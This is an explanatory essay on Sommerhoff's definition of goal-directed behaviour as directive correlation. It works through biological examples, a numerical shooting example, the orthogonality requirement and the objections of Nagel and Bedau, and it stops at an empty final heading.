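# Sommerhoff's Directive Correlation: A Formal Definition of Goal-Directedness

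## What Sommerhoff set out to define

Directive correlation is a definition of goal-directed behaviour that Gerd Sommerhoff published in his 1950 book *Analytical Biology*. Sommerhoff wanted to state, in terms a physicist could accept, what a healing wound might have in common with a missile that steers itself to its target. His definition, which doesn't refer to wishes, plans or minds, describes a relation between what a system does and the circumstances it has to cope with. Both depend on an earlier event, and they match in the way a particular outcome requires. If that event had gone somewhat differently, both would have changed and still matched.

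Sommerhoff (1915–2002) studied engineering at the Zurich Polytechnic and then philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. He later taught science in English schools while writing his theoretical work.

*Analytical Biology* is a little over two hundred pages long. The embryologist C. H. Waddington reviewed it for *Nature* in "The Logic of Adaptation" (1951). Sommerhoff kept returning to its central idea for forty years. His chapter "The Abstract Characteristics of Living Systems" appeared in F. E. Emery's Penguin reader *Systems Thinking* (1969), and *Logic of the Living Brain* followed in 1974. *Life, Brain and Consciousness* (1990) again starts from the general dynamics of living systems and works up to the physical processes of consciousness.

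### Why purpose was a problem

Biologists can hardly describe their subject without mentioning outcomes. They say that salmon leap at a waterfall to get upstream, and that bone marrow makes new red cells to replace those lost through bleeding. Each statement explains a present event by a later one that may never happen. This kind of explanation is called teleology, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728.

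Aristotle counted the end for which a thing happens as one of its causes, the "final cause". Physics after Galileo and Newton kept only his "efficient cause", the earlier event that brings a later one about. In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Ernst von Glasersfeld writes that modern scientists are hostile to final causes because what has not yet occurred cannot determine what is occurring now. He cites the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition". Some salmon leap just as the others do but never get over the waterfall, so the outcome that was supposed to explain their leaping never occurs.

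Backward causation was only one of the objections to talk of purpose in biology. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later gave four reasons why such talk remains controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists them. Talk of purpose seems to bring in a special life-force and to make the future act on the present, and for both reasons it seems to conflict with explanation by mechanism. It also seems to attribute minds to things that have none.

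The complaints are hard to answer together because a reply to one tends to run into another. Vitalists such as the embryologist Hans Driesch, who wrote of an "entelechy" at work in the organism, held that physical properties alone could not account for the organisation of living things. They could then say what guides a growing embryo, but only by adding a force that physics does not contain. Another proposal starts from human action. When someone walks to the shop for milk, the intention to buy milk comes before the walk, so the cause precedes its effect. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Okasha reviews this proposal and Nagel's reply to it. Nagel granted that it solved the problem of time but denied that it worked as a general account, because most of the cases that interest biologists involve no intention. A tadpole, for example, develops into a frog although nothing in its genetic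 material resembles a desire or a belief.

Darwin's theory also leaves the question open. Natural selection explains how organisms came to have their mechanisms, but not what makes a process, while it is running, directed at one outcome rather than another. This is because a goal is different from a function. A stag's antlers have a function, as Okasha notes, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, since antlers do not do anything. Even when a behaviour has both, they can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps can show that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Its function is the separate benefit that selection favoured, which Wright thought was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators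 is more likely. Goal and function usually coincide, but someone who knew only the evolutionary history of the plankton would not yet know the goal of their movement.

In 1943, before Sommerhoff wrote, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow equated purposeful behaviour with control by negative feedback, without appealing to life-forces or minds. Sommerhoff wanted a more general definition, and it had to cover a wide range of behaviour.

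### Russell's marks of directive activity

The best inventory of that behaviour from the period comes from E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist. A chapter of his book *The Directiveness of Organic Activities* (1945), since reprinted in abridged form as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018), gives five marks by which to recognise activity with a goal:

1. Action stops once it has reached the goal.
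2. Short of the goal, action usually carries on.
3. The action may vary. If one method fails, the organism may use another, and where several methods normally work together, more of one can make up for less of another.
4. The organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so that the end-state is more constant than the route to it.
5. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

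Several of Russell's cases also separate the goal from the stimulus. A mammal's body keeps the number of red cells in its blood near a normal level. After a haemorrhage the marrow makes more, and after a transfusion that raises the number too far, the body destroys the surplus. The body responds to the distance from the normal level, not to the bleeding or transfusion itself. When an experimenter bled a rabbit and then quickly restored the lost volume by transfusion, neither process followed, because that distance was now zero. Similarly, a beetle struggling on its back stops when offered something to cling to, although it has not righted itself.

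Persistence can be extreme. The northern flicker, a woodpecker, commonly lays between five and nine eggs, but one bird in Massachusetts laid seventy-one in seventy-three days when someone took an egg from its nest each day. Russell used such cases to show that persistence extends beyond behaviour to physiology. Persistence also need not be intelligent. A pair of sparrows built a nest in the gutter of Russell's roof and rebuilt it in the same place several times after it had been swept away. Any definition of goal-directedness therefore has to include systems that pursue their goals unintelligently.

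For variation he turned to *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached by one end inside a tube. If an experimenter directs a stream of carmine particles at it, the animal at first does nothing unusual, then bends away. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia, the fine hairs that draw in water, and drives the current off. If that fails too, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute, comes out, and contracts again, repeating this for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally it tears itself loose and swims away to build a tube elsewhere. The reversal sometimes comes before the bending. Healing wounds show the compensating kind of variation. One tissue pulls the edges of the wound together while another grows over the surface. According to the surgeon Alexis Carrel, whom Russell quotes, blocking either process makes the other speed up, and the wound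 closes along the same curve.

Compensation also has limits. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs rolls its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, and one that has lost both its hind and middle legs still pushes with the end of its abdomen. But a beetle that has lost only its forelegs is helpless. Goal-directedness in Russell's material is therefore always the ability to cope with some difficulties and not others, and a definition that treated it as all or nothing would not fit the beetle's behavior.

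These marks are good guides for a naturalist, but they do not add up to a definition. Russell did not claim that they did, and offered them as rules that hold "normally, though not invariably". The marks rely on the notion of a goal, so they can help only someone who has some idea of what the goal is. They also fit things that nobody wants to call goal-directed. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and takes it as obvious that only the woodpecker has a goal. Yet the pendulum has the first, second and fourth of Russell's marks, because it stays at its lowest point once friction has brought it to rest there, keeps swinging until then, and ends up there from many different starting positions. Only the third mark, variation of method, seems to separate the two, and using it to do so would require a precise account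 of "method".

The fifth mark is the most troublesome. "Not determined by conditions" could mean that the physical circumstances together leave the outcome open until something else decides it, which would put living things outside ordinary causation. It could also mean only that no single external condition fixes what the animal does, because the animal's own state and its other circumstances count as well. A thermostat would satisfy this milder reading. Russell leaned towards the stronger one. He concluded that directiveness is a fundamental characteristic of life, "shared by no inorganic system", and that neither mechanism nor conscious purpose explains it. He considered *Stentor*'s power to change its behaviour according to the result of its last attempt "essentially a psychological one".

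The botanist Agnes Arber pointed out that "effort" and "urge" belong to human psychology, and that writers on plants use them because they have no others. Russell agreed and wrote that biology needed new terms for activities that are purposive without being conscious.

### An objective property of organisms and machines

Sommerhoff set out to supply such terms, but he did not separate life from the rest of nature as Russell had. The fundamental problem of theoretical biology, as he put it, is how vast numbers of atoms, "blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic", can form organic wholes whose activities look purposeful, while each atom obeys physical and chemical laws. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, copied Sommerhoff's sentence about this problem into his journal in January 1952 (ashby.info, 1952). Sommerhoff assumed that atoms always obey physical law,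 which rules out a life-force. He also treated the purposeful look of the whole as a fact to be explained, whereas a stricter mechanist might have dismissed it as an illusion.

Since goal-directed systems are made of the same material as everything else, whatever distinguishes them must lie in how their parts and surroundings are connected. There is no reason why a machine could not have the right connections. Nagel, who approved of Sommerhoff's project, described it in similar terms. On his account, which Okasha reports, Sommerhoff wanted to say what makes a system goal-directed, whether the goal belongs to a person acting on purpose, an organism incapable of intentions, or something inanimate.

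An observation from *Logic of the Living Brain* shows how much of this Sommerhoff thought one could learn from behaviour. A rat learns its way through a maze to a box of food. The experimenter then floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, and it swims to the box. Swimming and running use the muscles in quite different sequences, so the rat cannot simply be replaying a chain of movements. Sommerhoff concluded that when behaviourist psychologists listed an animal's responses in different experiments, they were really listing "the goals rather than the movements", as von Glasersfeld quotes him. The outcome is the same in the dry maze and the flooded one. One can establish this without any view about what the rat thinks or wants, though the experiment does not show what inside the rat produces the swimming.

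Sommerhoff's project assumes that goal-directedness is an objective property, which a sceptic can question. Nagel himself raised this doubt in 1961. Before Newton, people believed that every body had its natural place, and they regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed. They changed their minds as physics improved. Nagel therefore thought it at least an open question whether the present division between systems with goals and systems without them has an objective basis in how those systems are organised. Patrick Suppes quotes the passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012). Nagel still endorsed the approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener as the most reasonable one available. Okasha is less satisfied, because Nagel and Mayr took for granted that they already knew which phenomena were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their analyses against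 that knowledge. But perhaps people project goals onto nature, out of a habit of seeing minds everywhere or because the projection is a useful way of thinking.

A definition of Sommerhoff's type can answer part of this worry. If it classifies systems by causal facts alone, two observers who agree on those facts and on which outcome they are asking about must classify a system the same way, however inclined each is to see minds in things. It is harder to show that these causal facts are the ones people have in mind when they speak of goals. That requires testing the definition on clear cases such as the woodpecker and the pendulum, so its exact wording matters. The wording relies on a few mathematical ideas.

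### The concepts the definition uses

A *variable* is anything about a system that can take different values, such as the temperature of a room or the number of red cells in a rabbit's blood. The *state* of a system is the set of values its variables have at one moment. The person describing the system chooses which variables to include, so a physiologist and a chemist may assign different states to the same rabbit. A system's *state space* is the set of all states it could be in. With two variables, this space can be drawn as a plane with one variable along each axis. Each point on the plane is a possible state, and the system's history is a path across it. Von Glasersfeld points out that change requires at least two observations of the same thing, which is why definitions in this field include a time for each variable.

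A *function*, in the mathematical sense, is a rule that assigns to each value of one variable exactly one value of another. If a heater burns one unit of gas for every degree the room is below twenty, the amount of gas it burns is a function of the room's temperature. It burns three units at seventeen degrees and five at fifteen. A function can also take several variables, as the area of a rectangle depends on both its length and its width. This sense is unrelated to the biological one, in which the function of gills is to obtain oxygen.

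Two variables are *correlated* when their values go together in some regular way. Statisticians measure the strength of a correlation by looking at many cases. A correlation requires more than one case, and this is the feature that matters for Sommerhoff's purposes. A man with an open umbrella on a wet day may be responding to the rain, or he may carry it open every day of the year. To find out, one has to know what he does, or would do, when it is dry.

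Correlated variables need not act on each other, because both may be effects of a *common cause*. A fall in air pressure makes a barometer's needle drop and also brings on a storm, but neither the needle nor the storm affects the other. When a sailor in a dinghy sees a gust coming across the water and leans out as it arrives, the gust causes both the push on the sail and, by way of the sailor's eyes, the lean. A stronger gust would have pushed harder and made the sailor lean out farther. A motor that shifted ballast on a signal from a wind gauge upwind would fit the same description, with no sailor aboard. In the dinghy, however, the match between lean and push keeps the boat level, whereas the storm would arrive whatever the barometer showed.

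## The definition step by step

The example of the sailor leaning out against a gust contains every element in the definition of directive correlation. Sommerhoff named each element, assigned it a time, and then stated how the elements must be connected.

### Three times and four items

The *coenetic variable*, c, comes first, at time t0. In the dinghy example, it is the strength of the approaching gust. The response and environmental variables both occur at a later time, t1. The *response variable*, a, is what the system does, here how far the sailor leans. The *environmental variable*, e, is the circumstance the response has to match, here how hard the wind pushes. The *focal condition*, G, comes last, at t2, and here it is that the boat stays level. G serves as the goal, whether or not anyone wants it.

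The definition gives the response and the environmental variable the same time so that any match between them, unless it is luck, must come from something earlier that affected both. The lean at t1 cannot be a reaction to the push at t1, because nerves and muscles take time to work.

The word "coenetic" refers to this shared origin. Fred Emery, a social scientist at London's Tavistock Institute, borrowed Sommerhoff's scheme to discuss how the social sciences should plan for the future. In *The Next Thirty Years*, Emery (1967) mistakenly traced the word to a Greek term for "beginning". It comes from the Greek *koinos*, meaning "common" or "shared", which is also the root of "coenobite", a monk who lives in a community. The correct derivation is more informative because many things come before the sailor's lean, but a coenetic variable has to be a common source of the lean and the push. The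 mistake didn't affect Emery's use of the idea, since his diagrams show causal processes running from t0 to both the response and the environmental conditions at t1.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, identify the coenetic variable c with the disturbances that tend to drive the outcome away from the goal. In their example, a hunter fires at a pheasant, and the disturbances include the bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's own posture at that moment. So c can include many quantities, and some of them can lie inside the system whose behaviour is in question.

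Emery extended the idea beyond disturbances. A man who lights a fire starts a process in his surroundings that he can then respond to by cooking or warming himself. His own act is the coenetic variable, and it is an opportunity rather than a threat. Emery reserved the word "adaptation" for cases in which c lies wholly in the environment, a distinction he credited to Sommerhoff. The definition requires only an earlier variable on which both a and e depend, so it can cover both the pheasant and the fire.

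### From words to symbols

A response and an environmental variable are directively correlated with respect to an outcome when both depend on an earlier variable and, for every value of that variable in some set, they match in the way the outcome requires.

Putting this into symbols takes two rules and one condition:

- a = r(c). The rule r gives the system's response for each value of the coenetic variable.
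- e = s(c). The rule s gives the circumstance that the same value of c leads to.
- f(a, e) = 0. This is the *matching condition*, which holds when response and circumstance fit each other as G requires.

Replacing a and e in the matching condition by the rules that produce them gives the core of the definition:

f(r(c), s(c)) = 0 for every c in a set C that has at least two members.

The function f measures mismatch and is zero when there is none. The definition applies to responses and circumstances of any kind, not only numerical ones, because one can let f be 0 for the pairs that match and 1 for all others. Conant and Ashby likewise stress that their formulation does not need continuous quantities, or even a way of measuring distances between outcomes.

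The formula alone would still count too many cases as directive correlation, because r and s might be constant. Suppose a paperweight holds papers down against the steady draught from a fan, and let c be the morning's headlines. The papers stay put whatever the headlines are, so the matching condition holds for every value of c. But neither the weight nor the draught depends on the headlines. The definition must therefore keep, as a separate clause, the requirement that the response a and the circumstance e both vary as c varies within C. As for the size of C, the formula requires only two members.

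Russell's example of a rabbit losing blood shows how the symbols apply to an organism. Let c be the amount of blood lost, e the resulting shortage of red cells, and a the number of extra red cells the marrow makes. The focal condition is a normal red cell count some time later, and the matching condition is a − e = 0. Heavier bleeding increases both the shortage and the number of cells the marrow makes.

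### A shooter and a crossing bird

A simple numerical example can be used to check each part of the definition. A bird crosses in front of a shooter at a constant speed of 10, 15 or 20 metres per second. The shooter sees it at t0 and fires half a second later, at t1. The shot arrives a tenth of a second after that, at t2. In the meantime the bird flies 1, 1.5 or 2 metres, and the shooter has to aim that far ahead of it, a distance called the lead. For simplicity, the bird and the shot are assumed to be points, so the shot hits only if the lead is exactly right.

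Here c is the bird's speed when the shooter sees it, e is its speed at the moment of firing, and a is the lead in metres. Since the bird keeps its speed, e = c. The focal condition G is that the shot hits the bird. For that, the lead must equal the distance the bird covers while the shot is in the air, so the matching condition is

f(a, e) = a − 0.1e = 0.

A shooter who adjusts the lead to the bird's speed follows the rule r(c) = 0.1c. The matching condition then becomes 0.1c − 0.1c = 0, which is true at all three speeds, so the shooter hits every time. A gun fixed at a lead of 1.5 metres has r(c) = 1.5 at every speed. The condition then becomes 1.5 − 0.1c = 0, which is true only when c is 15.

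Three leads and three speeds make nine possible pairs, and three of the nine are hits:

| Lead (a) | Bird at 10 m/s | Bird at 15 m/s | Bird at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Hit | Misses 0.5 m behind | Misses 1 m behind |
| 1.5 m | Misses 0.5 m ahead | Hit | Misses 0.5 m behind |
| 2 m | Misses 1 m ahead | Misses 0.5 m ahead | Hit |

A rule for the lead selects one cell in each column. The adjusting shooter's rule selects the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where all the hits are. The fixed gun stays in the middle row and hits once.

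Suppose a muddled shooter knows that the lead should vary with the bird's speed but has it backwards and leads slow birds by more. This shooter's rule is r(c) = 3 − 0.1c, which gives leads of 2, 1.5 and 1 metres. The rule selects the other diagonal, so the shooter hits only the bird at 15 m/s. The muddled shooter's lead depends on the bird's speed just as much as the good shooter's does, so sensitivity to circumstances is not enough for directive correlation. The response has to vary in the way that the outcome requires.

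The right way to respond depends partly on the bird. If the birds lose a fifth of their speed between t0 and t1, then s(c) = 0.8c, and the leads that hit are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 metres. A shooter who still uses a tenth of the speed seen at t0 now aims 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres too far ahead and misses all three. The directive correlation has gone even though the shooter hasn't changed, because it is a relation between what the shooter does and what the bird does. Nobody could establish it by examining the shooter alone. Emery makes a related point when he writes that an event is a stimulus for an organism only insofar as it belongs to processes outside the organism and predicts them. In these terms, the speed at t0 is worth responding to only because it predicts the speed at t1.

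### Why one hit proves nothing

Suppose a single bird flies past at 15 m/s and is shot down. The adjusting shooter, the fixed gun and the muddled shooter would all have led it by 1.5 metres, so an observer who saw nothing else could not tell which of the three had fired. In *Logic of the Living Brain*, Sommerhoff gives a similar example, in which a single peck at grain by a chicken might look the same as one by a dummy dressed convincingly enough in feathers.

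The difference lies in what each would have done if the bird had been faster or slower. The definition therefore requires *counterfactuals*, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. On any one occasion the bird has only one speed, and the other members of C are speeds it might have had. If C could consist of the actual speed alone, the fixed gun would satisfy the matching condition whenever a bird flew by at 15 m/s, and every lucky hit would count as goal-directed.

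A record of many shots at many birds can show whether the leads and speeds go together. This is good evidence, but it can't replace counterfactuals, because the two can go together by coincidence. An automatic gun on a timer might be set to lead by 1 metre for the first bird, 1.5 for the second and 2 for the third. If the birds happen to arrive at 10, 15 and 20 m/s, in that order, the gun hits all three, and the correlation between lead and speed is perfect. Yet if the first bird had flown at 20 m/s, the gun would still have led by 1 metre and missed, because its lead depends on the timer and not on the bird. An experimenter could expose this by releasing the birds in reverse order, in which case the gun would hit only the second.

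The verdict changes if someone connects the gun to the machine that launches the targets, so that one dial sets both the target's speed and the gun's lead. The response and the circumstance then both depend on an earlier variable, the position of the dial, and they match at every setting. The definition counts this as directive correlation, with the dial as the coenetic variable, even though the gun detects nothing. Sommerhoff's definition concerns how things are connected at the time, not who connected them. Readers who feel that the purpose here belongs to whoever did the wiring would need to add a condition about where the connections came from to exclude this case.

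Sommerhoff also stressed how unlikely such matches are. In a passage from his 1990 book, quoted by the statistician Julio Stern in *A Sharper Image* (2020), he wrote that the results of directive processes have "a high degree of a priori improbability", and that our wonder at living things is a reaction to it. In the nine-pair table, a shooter who picked one of the three leads at random would have one chance in three of hitting each bird, and one in twenty-seven of hitting all three. If leads and speeds vary continuously, the pairs that satisfy f(a, e) = 0 have a total probability of zero, as Stern points out.

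Improbability is a good reason to suspect a cause other than luck, but it cannot replace the counterfactual clause. Calculating it requires assuming how often each speed and each lead would occur by chance. If nine in ten birds flew at 15 m/s, the fixed gun would hit nine in ten without being any more responsive to them.

### Whether the match is necessary or sufficient

In the table, matching is *sufficient* for the goal, because every matching pair is a hit, and *necessary*, because every hit is a matching pair. Some accounts of directive correlation leave out one of these conditions, which changes which cases count.

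Conant and Ashby credit *Analytical Biology* with a scheme of five variables. Four correspond to c, a, e and G, and the fifth is the set of all possible outcomes, good and bad. On their account, a regulator is good if and only if it combines with the rest of the system to produce a good outcome "for all values of D", where D stands for the disturbances. Ashby had restated this in the language of sets. In the example, the shooter's lead and the bird's speed must produce a hit for every speed in C. The lead only has to be sufficient for a hit, so the criterion does not require that any other lead would have missed.

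Sommerhoff's 1969 chapter reverses the emphasis. In the passage Stern quotes, Sommerhoff writes that if an action is directed towards G, then at one moment or more during the action there are variables a and e, and a function f, such that f(a, e) = 0 is "a necessary condition for the subsequent occurrence of G". On this wording, a hit requires a matching lead but is not guaranteed by one. The statement is also weaker than a definition, because it gives a condition that directed actions must meet without implying that whatever meets it is directed. It does not mention an earlier variable on which a and e both depend.

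Two changes to the shooter's equipment show the difference. First, suppose one cartridge in five is a dud. A matching lead is still necessary for a hit, but no longer sufficient. When a cartridge fails to fire, the shot can still count as directed at the bird under the 1969 wording, but not under a criterion that requires success. Ordinary usage favours the 1969 wording, since when salmon fail to clear a waterfall, biologists do not conclude that they were leaping without a goal.

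If we replace the duds with sound cartridges whose pellets spread 0.6 metres to either side of the point of aim, every half-metre miss becomes a hit, so seven of the nine pairs succeed. An exact lead is still sufficient but no longer necessary. The fixed gun now hits all three birds, as does the shooter who adjusts, so adjusting makes no difference to the result. If the definition required only sufficiency, this adjustment would still count as directed at hitting the bird. The necessity condition rules it out by requiring that a bird be missed when the lead does not match its speed.

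A defender of the sufficiency reading could loosen the matching condition to accept any lead within 0.6 metres of the ideal one, which would make matching necessary and sufficient again. The fixed gun would still fail the definition because its response does not vary, but the idle adjustment would again satisfy it. Excluding the idle adjustment requires a further condition, that no single response would work for every circumstance in question. The original table already meets this condition because each speed has its own lead.

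Necessity alone is too weak as well. If f equals zero for every pair, the equation f(a, e) = 0 is always true, so it is a necessary condition for a hit and for anything else. Sommerhoff's chapter rules this out with a further requirement, *orthogonality*, under which the match must be "brought about by the mechanism involved" and must not follow from the description of the system. Stern's comparison with physics shows why an equation alone could not be enough. The law of refraction also relates two variables exactly, the angle at which light reaches a surface and the angle at which it continues, and light obeys it at every angle.

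The most useful version of the definition requires the response to be both necessary and sufficient for the goal, but only under stated background circumstances. Given a sound cartridge, a tight pattern of shot and an undisturbed bird, a matching lead is necessary and sufficient for a hit. A dud cartridge therefore leaves the directive correlation in place, because the relation concerns what the shooter's lead achieves when cartridges work. However, someone has to choose which circumstances count as background, and a generous enough choice could excuse any failure. For example, if the background included faster shot, a shooter who always misses could count as directively correlated with the birds.

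### No causation by the future

Explaining an event by its outcome has made people uneasy in physics as well as in biology. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the law of refraction from the principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. The principle explains why a ray bends at the surface of water by referring to a point the ray has not yet reached. Principles of this form became central to theoretical physics, but Stern reports that philosophers have continued to suspect that they imply causes running backwards in time. One could avoid this implication by assuming that a mind or controller surveys the possible paths in advance and chooses among them. This is a strange assumption to make about light. It may be natural for an organism, but it explains little if nobody knows how the controller works.

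Directive correlation avoids the difficulty without assuming foresight. In the example of the bird flying at 20 m/s, light from the bird reaches the shooter's eyes at t0. Over the next half-second, this light causes the shooter, through nerves and muscles, to aim with a lead of 2 metres. Meanwhile, the bird's wings keep it moving at that speed. At t1 the shooter fires, and a tenth of a second later the shot and the bird reach the same place. Every cause in this sequence comes before its effect. If a hawk had snatched the bird away while the shot was in the air, the lead would still have been 2 metres, for the same reasons.

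The goal enters the definition only through the matching condition. A bird at 20 m/s requires a lead of 2 metres because of how shot and birds move. This was already true at t0, and would have been true even if nobody had fired. The definition thus refers to a hit as a kind of outcome that certain combinations of lead and speed produce, not to the particular hit at t2 as something that acts on the shooter. To say that the shooter led by 2 metres *in order to* hit the bird is to say that the lead came from the bird's earlier speed, by a rule that would also have given the right lead for other speeds. Bedau thinks that theories of this family fail for other reasons, but he grants that they would avoid causation by the future and give goal-directed behaviour a kind of ordinary causal explanation.

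The definition still has to mention the goal of hitting the bird, even though events before t1 fully account for the lead in a single shot. Such events account equally well for the fixed gun's lead of 1.5 metres when the bird happens to fly at 15 m/s. They do not show that the adjusting shooter's lead would have fitted the other birds too, while the fixed gun's would not. This difference concerns a whole set of possible cases, and one can state it only by mentioning the outcome for which the leads are right.

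Sommerhoff's definition requires only that the shooter's rule be in force when the bird appears. It doesn't explain how the shooter came to have such a useful rule. Von Glasersfeld's answer for everyday purposes, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, is that past experience guides people. People who look for their car keys, or find their way down the stairs in a power failure, know what they want and rely on what they have learned. This explanation fits a shooter who has practised, but not a gun that an engineer has built to compute the lead, which can meet the definition on its first shot. Explaining where the rule came from requires the history of the shooter's practice or the engineer's work, all of which also comes before the shot.

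## The requirement that response and environment be independent

A response and a circumstance can match simply because they cannot differ. If you put a small weight in the left pan of a beam balance, that pan sinks and the right pan rises by the same distance. A heavier weight tilts the beam further, but the two distances stay equal. If c is the weight, a the rise of the right pan and e the fall of the left, then a and e both depend on c and satisfy a − e = 0 for every weight, as they must for the beam to stay straight. Nobody would say that the right pan rises in order to keep the beam straight, since the two distances are always equal when a rigid beam turns on its midpoint.

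Sommerhoff excluded such cases by requiring orthogonality. In his 1969 chapter, which Stern quotes, he wrote that the matching condition "is not implied by the axioms of the system", and that "random combinations of a and e are conceivable initial states". The axioms are the statements describing what the system consists of and how it works.

In geometry, orthogonal lines cross at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change your position along the other. If we draw a along one axis and e along another, the matching pairs form a line across the plane. Orthogonality means that the system could in principle start from points off that line, so if it ends up on the line, a mechanism must have brought it there. The nine pairs of leads and speeds in the shooting example meet this requirement, since someone could set the gun to lead by 1 metre while the bird flew at 20 m/s. The balance doesn't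 meet it, because one pan can't drop 2 centimetres while the other rises 1 unless the beam bends.

Philosophers often call the two variables "independent", which can mislead. In statistics, two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other, but a good shooter's lead depends on the bird's speed. Orthogonality concerns only which combinations of values are possible, so the variables can be orthogonal even when the mechanism produces only some of those combinations, as it does in directive correlation.

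### The equilibrium problem

Orthogonality also had the more ambitious purpose of separating systems that pursue goals from those that merely settle into a stable state. Nagel named two signs of goal-directed behaviour, which resemble some of Russell's marks. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the same outcome by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if, within limits, it compensates for disturbances along the way. He illustrated both with the way mammals keep their blood at about 90 per cent water, an example Bedau retells in simplified form. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in a way that restores the concentration.

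A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, even if someone flicks it on the way down. The equilibrium problem, as Bedau calls it, is to find a condition that excludes marbles and pendulums. The condition can't exclude everything that returns to a steady state, because the blood does that too and should still count as goal-directed.

Nagel refused to let the marble have a goal, because the term would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that faulty systems would get the wrong goals. For example, if diseased kidneys held the blood at 80 per cent water, 80 per cent would be their goal. If a system had a goal only when people took an interest in where it ended up, undiscovered animals would have no goals, and anyone who cared about a marble could give it one.

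Orthogonality seemed to offer a better solution. If a 5-gram marble lies 1 centimetre from the lowest point of a bowl with a 10-centimetre radius of curvature, gravity pulls it back with a force of about 0.005 newtons. At 2 centimetres the force is about 0.01 newtons. Force therefore matches displacement at every point, as a good shooter's lead matches the target's speed. However, a marble 1 centimetre out in this bowl cannot have the restoring force it would have at 2 centimetres. The displacement fixes the force, so the two are not orthogonal.

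### Nagel and the steam governor

Nagel adopted the requirement from Sommerhoff. Okasha finds it "somewhat obscure", but its purpose is clear enough. It is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from physical law, such as the marble's. Patrick Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980) sets out Nagel's full account, in which a goal-directed process must be plastic and persistent, and the variables that control it must be independent over the normal range of their values.

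Nagel illustrated this independence in his 1977 Dewey Lectures with James Watt's governor for steam engines. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing out, and a set of levers then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. Under a heavier load the engine still runs a little slower, because the arms have to hang lower to let in more steam, but it would slow much more without the governor.

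In the passage Bedau quotes, Nagel points out that when the governor is disconnected from the engine, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the ...". No known law of nature relates the two. They correspond only once somebody has joined the governor to the engine, which is why Nagel regarded the combined system as directed at a certain speed. He wrote that if the correspondence were a law of nature, the system would no longer count as goal-directed.

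The word "known" makes the requirement depend on the state of science, as Suppes notes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Nagel accepted this as an honest admission. But it is awkward for anyone who, like Sommerhoff, wants goal-directedness to be an objective property, because a system could lose its goal when physicists discovered a law, even if the system itself did not change. Referring to the laws themselves, known or not, would be safer. Discovering a law could then show that people had been wrong to think a system had a goal, as they were with falling stones, but it could not change whether the system had one.

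### Bedau's versions of the requirement

Bedau's complaint is that Nagel never made clear which variables had to be independent. He therefore tries several possibilities, most of them on pendulums.

The simplest version of the requirement is that at least two independent variables must govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum or marble, but little else. Bedau imagines one pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band, which changes length with the temperature, and another that hangs from a balloon, so that the pull of gravity on the bob varies as the balloon rises and falls. Temperature and air pressure are not determined by gravity, so both pendulums meet the requirement, though neither is goal-directed. Air resistance and other outside influences affect nearly every real pendulum, so a requirement of this kind admits far too many systems.

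Perhaps the temperature and the balloon's height are irrelevant, because gravity alone brings the bob back, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the blood's balance. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums, but it doesn't exclude Bedau's example of a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull that bob towards its lowest point, yet it has no goal. The requirement arguably also excludes too much, since Nagel's own governor acts on the engine only through the steam valve.

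Requiring that the restoring forces also be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism are not coordinated. But it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, one of the clearest examples of a goal-directed system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water and not to each other. Bedau argues that, even with this requirement, the definition admits some complex systems that have no goals.

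Sommerhoff's requirement concerns how the combined action of the kidneys and muscles relates to what the animal has drunk or sweated out. These attempts all look instead for independence between the kidneys and the muscles. Bedau comes closer when he asks for the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones. All his pendulums fail this test, since the restoring force depends on how far the bob has moved, but almost every working goal-directed system fails it too. After a long drink, the kidneys speed up because of the extra water, and if they didn't, they would not be regulating anything. Taken literally, the test demands statistical independence, which no good regulator can have.

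The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had pressed Nagel on this point, and Nagel replied that the disturbing and restoring variables must be independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. This suits the governor, whose arms and engine vary independently once someone takes the machine apart. Bedau answers that if someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns, so displacement and restoring force no longer balance. They had balanced only because of how someone had put the marble and bowl together, as in the steam engine. If the governor meets the requirement because dismantling destroys the balance, the marble does too.

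Bedau also considers the philosopher Robert Van Gulick's suggestion that the link between disturbance and response must not be too simple or direct. He replies by describing a machine with pendulums hanging from other pendulums, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The links in this machine are very indirect, but it still has no goal.

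### A reply from Sommerhoff's own wording

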